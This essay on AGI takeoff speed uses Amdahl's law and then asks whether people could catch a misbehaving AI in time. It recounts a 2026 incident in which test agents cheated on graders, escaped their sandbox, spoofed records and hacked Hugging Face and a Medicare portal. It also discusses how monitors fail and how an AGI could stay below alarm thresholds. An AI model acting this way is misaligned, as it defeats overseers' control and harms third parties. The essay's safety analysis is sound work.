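The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time. Engineers use the resulting formula for parallel computers, but it applies equally well to a mind that thinks fast and must wait for slower events in the world.

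Suppose a job takes one unit of time at human speed. Let *f* be the share of that time spent thinking, and let *s* be how many times faster the AGI thinks than a person.

1. The thinking used to take *f*. It now takes *f*/*s*.
2. Everything else, such as waiting for replies or for concrete to set, still takes 1 − *f*.
3. The whole job therefore takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*.
4. The old time was 1, so dividing it by the new time gives the gain:

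overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *s* = 1,000 and *f* = 0.5, for example, the job takes 0.5 + 0.0005 units, so the AGI finishes only about twice as fast as a person.

| Share of the job that is thinking (*f*) | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
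| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

When thinking takes up nine tenths of the time a job requires, a hundredfold speed-up in thinking achieves most of what instant thinking would. The dispute over whether AGI could think 100 or 10,000 times faster than people therefore matters little, except for jobs that consist almost entirely of thought.

The formula assumes that thinking and waiting do not overlap. If the AGI can think while it waits, the job takes as long as the longer of the two instead of their sum. This at most halves the time.

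Nobody has measured *f* for whole fields of work. The timings below are invented, and each describes one round of a typical project.

| Activity | One round at human speed | *f* | Speed-up with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 364 days on a proof, then a day for a computer to check it | 0.997 | 365 |
| Software | 19 days of design and coding, then a day of builds and tests | 0.95 | 20 |
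| Persuasion | 10 days writing to donors, then 20 days waiting for answers | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Biology | A week of planning and analysis, and 3 weeks growing cells | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Manufacturing | 6 months designing a factory, then 2 years building it | 0.2 | 1.25 |

Mathematics ranks first because a proof needs nothing from the outside world. But Luuk points out that a theorem gives nobody physical power until someone builds something with it.

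Persuasion could go almost anywhere in the table. A reply in a live chat argument may take seconds, while a campaign to change a party's policy takes years, mostly spent waiting for other people. Holding many conversations at once wouldn't make any one person change their mind sooner.

Luuk, who works at Pfizer, says the waits in drug development grow from days or weeks for making a new compound, to weeks or months for testing whether it is toxic, to years for clinical trials. AI research has to wait for training runs and new chips, so its delays fall somewhere between those of software and manufacturing. Diminishing returns would also increase the amount of thinking it requires.

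### More code, but not many more releases

Software is a good place to test this, because AI already writes a lot of it and programmers leave records of nearly everything they do. The evidence comes from people using AI as a tool, so it shows what happens when one part of a job speeds up, not what an independent AGI could do.

In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests (batches of changes that programmers submit for others to check and add to a project) among 802 developers. If the AI did its share of the work instantly, Amdahl's law implies that this share used to take about 52 percent of the time. If the AI took any time, the share must have been larger.

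A pull request is only a proposal, and users don't get the change until the project releases a new version. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent.

Under Amdahl's law, that gap would appear if coding took up about 36 percent of the time between releases. Even instant coding would then raise the rate of releases by only 56 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the changes, and work out why a customer's machine keeps crashing.

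This estimate is rough. The 180 percent figure is the top of a range, and a release may contain more improvements than it used to, so the number of releases could understate progress. Teams may also still be reviewing code as they did when people wrote all of it. If AI took over the reviewing and testing too, *f* would rise and so would the ceiling.

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows how much thinking speed can achieve when little else slows the work. Porting a program means rewriting it in another language or for another system. AI ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. An engineer porting 500 lines every working day would have needed more than four years.

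This is a single project with no comparison group, and ports suit AI unusually well. Nobody has to decide what the program should do, because the old version already does it, and a computer can check the new version against the old one. We also can't tell from the result how fast any one copy of the AI was thinking, since many copies can divide up a port.

Even here, writing the code probably took only a small part of the 11 days. At ten tokens a line, the port comes to about 5.4 million tokens, which a single copy of a model as fast as GPT-6 Astra could write in a little over a day. The rest of the time must have gone to work such as reading the old code, running tests and fixing mistakes.

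### Adoption at human speed

Software companies can at least change their own products when they like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that most of the economy can't move that fast. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread through society as electricity and the internet did, rather than act on society from outside as an independent superintelligence. A normal technology in this sense can still be as important as those two.

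Narayanan and Kapoor separate new methods, products that use them, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own pace. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, uses law firms as an example. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. The reviewer reports that Narayanan and Kapoor see diffusion as a distant goal for most generative AI.

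"AI as Normal Technology" argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption runs decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. Suppose an AGI designs a better heart valve in an afternoon. Regulators still want to see how patients do over the five years after surgery, surgeons have to learn to fit the valve, and hospitals have to fund it. These steps would take just as long if a human team had spent ten years on the design.

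Narayanan reports, in slides headed "Adoption happens at human speed", that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. By Amdahl's law, the gain from faster AI is limited by the share of work people use it for. Even if AI had finished 3.5 percent of working hours instantly, output per hour would have risen by less than 4 percent. A larger gain would require people to use AI for more of their work.

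Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in a companion essay in September 2025. According to daily.dev's summary, people can get access to AI tools instantly, but organisations need time to make them useful. The essay also explains that compromise with the *AI 2027* scenario is difficult because the two sides disagree about how technology changes society. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make the related complaint that people writing about AGI often treat it as a magical solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

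One critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, since we would expect a slow start both from a normal technology and from one that later stops being normal. An AGI could also do much of the work of adoption itself, such as connecting its software to a hospital's old records system or training the staff.

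The argument has a more serious gap when the concern is danger rather than economic growth. Adoption is slow because customers have to agree to it. A hospital may take ten years to approve an AI that reads scans, but an AI that breaks into the hospital's computers doesn't need approval. It would still depend on other people for some things, such as moving money through banks and getting equipment from suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a strong case about how soon AI will transform medicine, but a weaker one about how soon a hostile AGI could do harm.

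### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI's effects to come much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he also thinks that factors other than intelligence will determine how fast they come. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

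He rejects the idea that such a country would transform the world within seconds or days. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and he suggests asking in the same way what runs out when intelligence is plentiful. He lists five limits:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals and machines take their own time, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another.
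- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- *Human constraints.* Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out many shortcuts.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

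Amodei thinks greater intelligence will gradually make it possible to get around many of these limits. Scientists might learn to run experiments in a dish that used to require live animals, or build an instrument to collect the missing data. Many of the limits that may look fixed over a few months could loosen over ten years.

Biology is his main example. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. He expects AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as often. AI for Less Suffering quotes his conclusion that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

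As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or laboratory time. He also points to delays that more thought could have avoided. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of bacteria's immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This supports his view that biology is short of good ideas as well as experiments. But he picked examples that succeeded, so we can't tell from them how many equally clever ideas failed in the laboratory.

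Even Amodei expects only about a tenfold gain from minds that think up to a hundred times faster. If speed were their only advantage, thinking would have to make up about 91 percent of the work of biology, by Amdahl's law. The share he has in mind may be smaller, since his AIs are also smarter and more numerous than human biologists. His estimate covers progress across a whole field, which can run many experiments at once, so *f* can be far lower for a single round of laboratory work, as in the table above.

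His fourth limit depends on the AI's aims. Amodei says an AI with good values wouldn't want to break laws or hurt people, and he leaves AIs with bad values to a separate discussion of risk. Some delays, such as the long wait for clinical trial approval, would therefore slow down only an AGI that respected them.

### A simulation with smarter guesses

Luuk has tried to put numbers on these limits with a computer simulation. An agent searches through 100 possible discoveries, some of which it can test only after it has made others. In most versions, Luuk also adds ideas that lead nowhere. Each round goes as follows:

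1. The agent lists the untested ideas that it already knows enough to test.
2. With a probability called β, it picks the best idea on the list. Otherwise it picks one at random.
3. It tests the idea, which takes a fixed amount of time whether or not the idea works.
4. If the idea works, the agent learns something, and new ideas may become testable.

Luuk treats β as the agent's intelligence, which is 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that each agent needed to make every discovery open to it.

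| Simulated world | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most things already known, no useless ideas added | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most things already known, three useless ideas for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Little known, nine useless ideas for each real one | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same, but ten key tests need slow approval | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
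| Little known, and every test takes 100 times longer | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |

When the problem becomes harder, the gain rises from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary agent wastes a lot of time on useless ideas. The superintelligent agent itself takes slightly longer than before. Luuk concludes that a big advantage over people needn't mean rapid progress. Even an agent that always picks the best idea needs 902 units of time when tests are slow, compared with 9.4 when they are fast.

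The simulation can't show what faster thinking would achieve, because its agents pick each test instantly. That makes *f* zero, so even a millionfold increase in thinking speed would change nothing. Speed would matter only if the agent used the extra time to choose better tests, which would raise β. This is plausible, since an AGI thinking at 100 times human speed would have nearly six subjective years during a three-week experiment to plan the next one.

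The size of the gain also depends heavily on what Luuk assumed. If *r* is the share of ideas on the list that work, an agent picks a good one with probability:

β + (1 − β) × *r*

When hardly any ideas work, *r* is close to zero and only β matters. The superintelligent agent then does at most 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times as well as the ordinary one, and it comes close to that in the hardest worlds. In those worlds, it does about 55 times as well as a much weaker agent with a β of 0.009. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody has measured β for a human scientist.

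The simulation shows how the limits combine. If a goal requires ten tests in a row, and each takes a month, even an agent that chooses tests perfectly needs at least ten months. The simulation also shows why fixed delays slow a more capable agent by a larger factor. Slow approvals made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary one 1.6 times as long. The superintelligent agent had been wasting so little time that the approvals made up most of its new total.

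The agents in Luuk's simulation test one idea at a time, get only a yes or no from each test, and can't invent a faster test. Luuk argues that a new method would itself need slow testing before anyone could trust it, but admits that better instruments could then make later tests much faster, which the simulation leaves out. Luuk accepts that progress could be very fast in purely digital fields, where a test may take a fraction of a second.

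### Ways around the slow steps

Amdahl's law limits the speedup from fast thinking when the way of doing a job is fixed. But a fast mind can choose a different way, such as one that reaches the same goal with much more thinking and much less slow work.

| Route | Thinking at human speed | Slow steps | Total for a person | Total at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly building and testing | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 8 years |
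| Mostly thinking | 50 years | 3 months | 50 years | 9 months |

A person would take the first route, where thinking is only a fifth of the work and instant thought would save just two years. The AGI would take the second and finish in about a thirteenth of the person's time. How people spend their time now therefore isn't enough to judge what a fast AGI could do, because people avoid routes that would take them 50 years of thought.

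Such routes do exist in some fields. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which used to take researchers months of laboratory work to find. But it learned to do this from shapes that experimenters had spent decades collecting. Reasoning can also reach a correct answer long before experiments confirm it. As Luuk notes, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. An AGI could skip the wait by acting on an untested theory, but it would sometimes be wrong.

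Another way to save time is to run experiments in parallel. If a thousand independent experiments each take three weeks, a large enough laboratory can finish them all in three weeks. But ten experiments that each build on the previous result take 30 weeks, however many laboratories are available. Amodei believes many of biology's big discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another. Luuk replies that the most important tests often do come in sequence, and that running thousands at once takes a lot of money, equipment and permission. Both could be right, since a field can have hundreds of separate problems that each take years to solve.

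An AGI could also direct people, as the head of a laboratory directs students. Suppose each worker needs ten minutes of a human manager's thought per hour. A human manager could keep six people busy, while an AGI that thinks 100 times faster could keep 600 busy. These workers would still work at human speed, though, and the AGI would have to pay them, correct their mistakes and give them a reason not to question the purpose of the work.

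The choice of route probably matters most for an AGI that wanted power. It would need only one quick route, and it could avoid any that required many rounds of building and testing. Being able to choose might also give it a quicker route to superintelligence, in which case takeoff wouldn't stay soft.

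## Whether people could notice and respond in time

If an AGI needs years to gain power, people can use that time to stop it only if they notice what it is doing and agree on a response. Those who hope for a soft takeoff usually assume that people could do both, an assumption that is easy to miss because some definitions of "soft" already include it.

### Soft by definition

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how several failures could combine to cause an accident. The catastrophe at the top of the tree happens only if a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and then acts unsafely. The tree divides takeoffs into hard ones, which are fast and give people no opportunity to intervene, and soft ones, which are slow and allow significant intervention. Either kind can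 come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software.

Much of the advice in the model depends on whether takeoff is hard or soft. Nobody can adjust the AI once a hard takeoff begins, so its designers have to get it right beforehand. In a soft takeoff, trainers could reward and punish the AI as it grows, a little as parents raise a child. People might also keep up with it for a while by enhancing their own abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces. The tree contains no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought many of the numbers were too uncertain.

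A takeoff can last fifteen years and still include a weekend in which an AGI does something nobody can reverse, even though these definitions imply that a soft takeoff always leaves people room to act. Barrett and Baum mention a similar problem in a footnote. An AI that gets more hardware than its designers intended could perhaps get most of the world's hardware at once, so a takeoff that started slowly might not stay slow.

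A soft takeoff gives people more time between one generation of AI and the next. They can use those months or years to study failures, write rules and build better safeguards. But a soft takeoff may give them no extra time to respond once a particular failure starts. The damage can become irreversible within minutes or days, depending on how fast the AI acts.

In a single incident, people succeed if:

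time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the damage is permanent

Suppose software raises an alarm after 10 minutes, an engineer takes 20 minutes to work out what is happening, a manager takes 25 to approve a shutdown, and the servers take 5 to stop. The whole response takes an hour, which is fast enough if the AGI needs a day to copy itself elsewhere, but not if it needs 40 minutes. In that hour, an AGI running at 100 times human speed would have more than four subjective days to work.

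### When only one side speeds up

Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), examines what goes wrong when one part of a loop speeds up and another doesn't. Someone who reacts too slowly when steering a boat turns too far, then overcorrects. Control can also fail suddenly, because a regulator that can no longer keep up with what it regulates may be worse than no regulator.

If a computer worm doubles the number of machines it controls every day, defenders who take three days to respond face a problem eight times larger than the one they first saw. If it doubles every hour, three days allows 72 doublings, and the worm runs out of machines to infect long before they act.

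Sandberg describes several ways to lose control. People may be unable to follow a system, or to work out quickly enough what to do about it. Every part of a system may behave well while the whole behaves badly. Parts that run at different speeds may fail to coordinate. He points out that an empire can't function if a rebellious province can raise an army before troops arrive from the capital. The usual solution is to let local governors act on their own. For AI, this would mean letting an automated monitor stop a system without waiting for a person, which is fast but requires people to trust the monitor.

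Competition makes it harder to keep people involved. The slowest participant sets the pace of any conversation, so fast systems have a reason to deal mostly with one another. Sandberg gives the example of a drone pilot, who is the slowest part of the system but has to decide whether an attack is morally acceptable. That takes time, and the pilot gets the blame for both delays and bad decisions. Sandberg also cites a model of a race to build powerful AI in which safety work slows each team down. The teams tend to neglect safety, especially when they know how far their rivals have got.

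A fast decision also has to rely on whatever information has already arrived. In October 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped. Sandberg uses this example to show how sensitive trading algorithms are to news they misinterpret. Checking the message would have taken too long, and once the price was moving, even a trader who knew the truth couldn't safely ignore what other traders were doing.

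Some deadlines depend on physics rather than on anybody's choices. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough time for a phone call. It takes about five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi. If Pakistan or India launched one by accident, the two governments would have very little time to find that out, even if they had spent many years of peace preparing.

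### Five seconds in the stock market

Automated trading has already failed faster than people could respond. According to Sandberg, delays in electronic trading fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the 2010 flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the main American share index. The program sold in proportion to the market's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

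The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 percent in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, when the exchange's software stopped trading in them for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to rise, and by about three o'clock most shares were back near their earlier prices. A person could hardly have understood the problem in five seconds, but the pause gave other buyers time to return.

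That June, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. If the price of a covered share moved by 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. Regulators later replaced the circuit breakers with limits that block trades at prices too far from recent ones.

Markets are an easy place to install a circuit breaker. The exchange already measures the price and has the authority to stop trading, and a few seconds' delay does little harm. The exchange could even cancel the most absurd trades afterwards. Sandberg warns that a circuit breaker works only if its trigger catches dangerous events without constantly reacting to harmless ones. Otherwise it stops only the failures its designers thought of and gives people a false sense of security.

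No single measure is as informative about an AGI as price is about a market. A monitor could watch for a sudden rise in messages, network requests or changes to access rights. But an AGI that knew what level would trigger an alarm could stay just below it. People also could not undo the theft of a secret.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Many of the agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

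| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message on an improvised message board, asking for a file it needs |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the forbidden access and activity on the board |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that nobody needs to stop it |
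| July 4–5 | The agents overload an internal service. Investigators find that agents have taken control of it, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and create a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
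| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate new activity on its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 took part in the attack. At ten seconds a message, one person would need 24 eight-hour days to read them all.

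The attack was fast, but probably not because each agent acted very quickly. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or one every 22 seconds on average. On July 11, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or one about every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

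No single human hacker could keep that up for a day and a night, but a large team working in shifts might. If 700 agents shared the 17,600 actions equally, each took only about 25. The logs are incomplete, and much of the agents' work happened inside OpenAI. Still, judging by these figures, the agents seem to have benefited more from their numbers and from working around the clock than from thinking extremely fast.

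### Where the time went

Most of the delay came from people and their tools for monitoring the agents. The June 27 alert reached OpenAI's staff two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face's systems began. They investigated, saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, and let the test continue. Staff already had the alert when they made that decision, so a faster one would not have helped.

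On July 5 they found something much more serious and took the service offline the same day, but they resumed testing two days later. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the messages, or even know about the board, although another team had noticed activity on it in May. A company can lose weeks this way even if every employee works quickly.

The agents' speed mattered more after July 7. They were back on the internet within about a day. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, they needed only four hours to develop a way to cheat on all the tasks in the test. A company that reviewed its tests every Monday would have missed most of this.

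Finding out who was responsible took another week. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

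Hugging Face also had the simpler problem that the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

The incident is weak evidence that AI already moves too fast for people to respond, and better evidence that people respond slowly even when they could be quick. OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals. Pausing the tests on June 27 until engineers had found and fixed the weaknesses might well have prevented the attack.

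Outsiders can't fully check this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13, which leaves out the June decision and the week after the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

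OpenAI found that these agents tried to deceive the software that graded them but made little attempt to hide from human reviewers. They described their deceptions openly in their written reasoning. An AGI that wanted to avoid people's attention would presumably leave fewer clues and be harder to catch.

A second case had much longer delays. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on June 18. OpenAI learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later, and told the government on September 10, at least ten days after that. The agents' speed may have helped them get in, but it doesn't explain the delay in telling the government. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI told the victim on the day it found the connection.

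### Warnings, monitors and brakes

The same events can be read hopefully, because the agents' abilities and misbehaviour grew gradually. They requested a missing file, then gained forbidden internet access, and then took control of an internal service before attacking another company. People had about two months of warnings. If AI continues to fail in small ways before it fails in large ones, a soft takeoff should provide many more warnings.

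Companies can also learn to use these warnings better. OpenAI is extending its monitors, which are AI systems that read the agents' reasoning and actions, to more of its training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

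That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what to look for. A fairer test would include incidents the monitor's designers had never seen and count false alarms. An alert also doesn't guarantee a response, as the events of June 27 showed. The new rule may help most when staff are unsure, because an unexplained alarm should now stop a test.

People can use AI to notice and analyse attacks faster than they could alone. Hugging Face first noticed the attack with the help of AI that sorts through security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours, which it says would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. A company that prepared such a model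 in advance would avoid this delay.

Developers can also run an AGI as more copies at a slower speed, which might reduce total output only slightly. Each copy would no longer have extra time to plan between human decisions. But people would have many more agents to watch, and the number of agents was already a problem in July.

A less restrictive option is to let an AGI think quickly but delay its riskiest actions. For example, it could do a month's worth of planning in a few hours, then wait a day for approval before changing anything outside its own environment. Sandberg notes that governments can impose speed limits, such as deliberate delays on stock exchanges. A company that added such delays alone would lose work to its rivals, so a rule that applied to all companies would be easier to keep.

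Developers also showed in 2026 that they can stop training. OpenAI halted all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack on July 25. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares models for release, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which began on August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

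In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and the Associated Press then reported that the company had paused training of its latest models. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would pause nearly all work in which its most capable models used tools. Pausing must have been expensive for a company with rivals close behind, so it counts against the view that competition makes stopping impossible.

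But these pauses came after agents had already gone where they shouldn't, and the agents' owners decided how long the pauses lasted. Even a willing developer needed time to find every copy. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. By July 23, it had shut down the work it knew of on that family of models, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. For an AGI at 100 times human speed, those nine days would be about two and a half subjective years. If the AGI had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, its developer couldn't have completed the shutdown.

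### When the monitor has the same blind spot

Two monitors are better than one only if they fail in different ways. If each misses one incident in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one incident in a hundred, but if the second is a copy of the first, they will still miss one in ten. Developers often build monitors from models much like the ones being monitored, with similar data and training, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

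OpenAI recommends several independent safeguards for this reason. Software that counts network connections, for instance, doesn't depend on a language model to judge whether an agent's explanation sounds reasonable. But this software could miss an agent that steals information slowly, while a monitor that reads the agent's plans might catch it.

A monitor can also fail because the agent controls some of the monitor's input. According to noze, METR found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its own graders and monitors finally used. Both can be true if the agents forged some records while OpenAI kept others out of their reach. Investigators have to rely on the records agents can't alter, so developers need to protect those records even from agents that have taken over all the surrounding systems.

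Making monitors more sensitive creates more false alarms for people to check. If a company runs a million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it gets 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes half an hour to check, the company needs more than 60 people checking alarms full-time. It could give the checking to another AI, or raise the monitor's threshold and miss more real incidents. Human review already limits how quickly software companies can release AI-written code, and it could also limit safety monitoring.

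Despite these objections, an imperfect monitor that reacts in seconds could have stopped most of what happened in July. The objections matter more against an AGI that looks for the monitor's mistakes, because it can keep searching for the one incident in ten that nobody will see.

### Lessons that arrive late

People who expect a soft takeoff to be safer mostly hope that it will leave time to learn from mistakes. When something went wrong, people would find out why and make the next generation better. This works only if they find the cause before the next generation arrives.

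After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigators to trace failures like this to their causes, including the specific training that may have encouraged them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

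Suppose an investigation takes three months, and developers need another six to build and test a remedy. If new generations of AI appear every two years, the remedy is ready fifteen months before the next one. If they appear every six months, the next generation has already been in use for three months when the remedy is ready. The length of the takeoff doesn't determine which case occurs, because new models could still appear every few months during a fifteen-year takeoff.

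The summer of 2026 was closer to the second case. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on August 26, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra eight days later, on September 3. The model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. But another internal model, which had taken over parts of OpenAI's own systems on July 19, came from the same family as Astra, with different later training. OpenAI had started to apply what it learned before the reports came out, so it had more than eight days, but still only weeks, and Astra was already nearly finished during that time.

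Small steps between generations reduce this problem. If next year's model closely resembles this year's, a safeguard that arrives one generation late may still work. The danger is greatest when a small gain in ability changes what an AI does, such as when it can first tell that it would get away with something. Harms argues that an AI too weak to win has little reason to plot. If so, people would learn from minor failures about careless AI, but not about AI that waits until it is strong enough to win.

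Training could also make warnings rarer without making AI safer. If developers train a model until its monitor stops raising alarms, they may have removed the bad behaviour, or they may have taught the model to hide it. A writer at Planned Obsolescence who took part in the investigation called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. That is a guess, and the September disclosures were arguably another warning, but people can't count on getting more.

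### A century in ten years

People will find it harder to learn and respond in time if AI speeds up the rest of science and technology too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that advanced AI will likely produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It illustrates this pace by compressing everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 into the ten years after 1925.

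In this version of history, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. People walk on the moon in 1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

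MacAskill and Moorhouse are mainly worried about uneven acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people's thoughts, meetings and elections don't. In the second version of their thought experiment, the century lasts as long as it really did, but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Inventions arrive when they did in reality, but people have a tenth of the time to understand them, argue about them and correct mistakes.

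The comparison probably exaggerates how much faster every crisis would unfold. The pace of the 1962 crisis depended partly on ships crossing the Atlantic, and faster research wouldn't by itself make ships sail ten times faster. Governments can also hurry in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall, and they expect AI advisers to help people decide. But people would still have to read the advice, and some institutions' rules require waiting periods.

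Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. In 2020, when thousands of people were dying of COVID-19 every week, one of these committees met to discuss the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology moved ten times faster, a 15-day notice period would cover 150 days of progress at the old pace. Legislators could shorten such periods now, before a year of debate covers ten years of progress.
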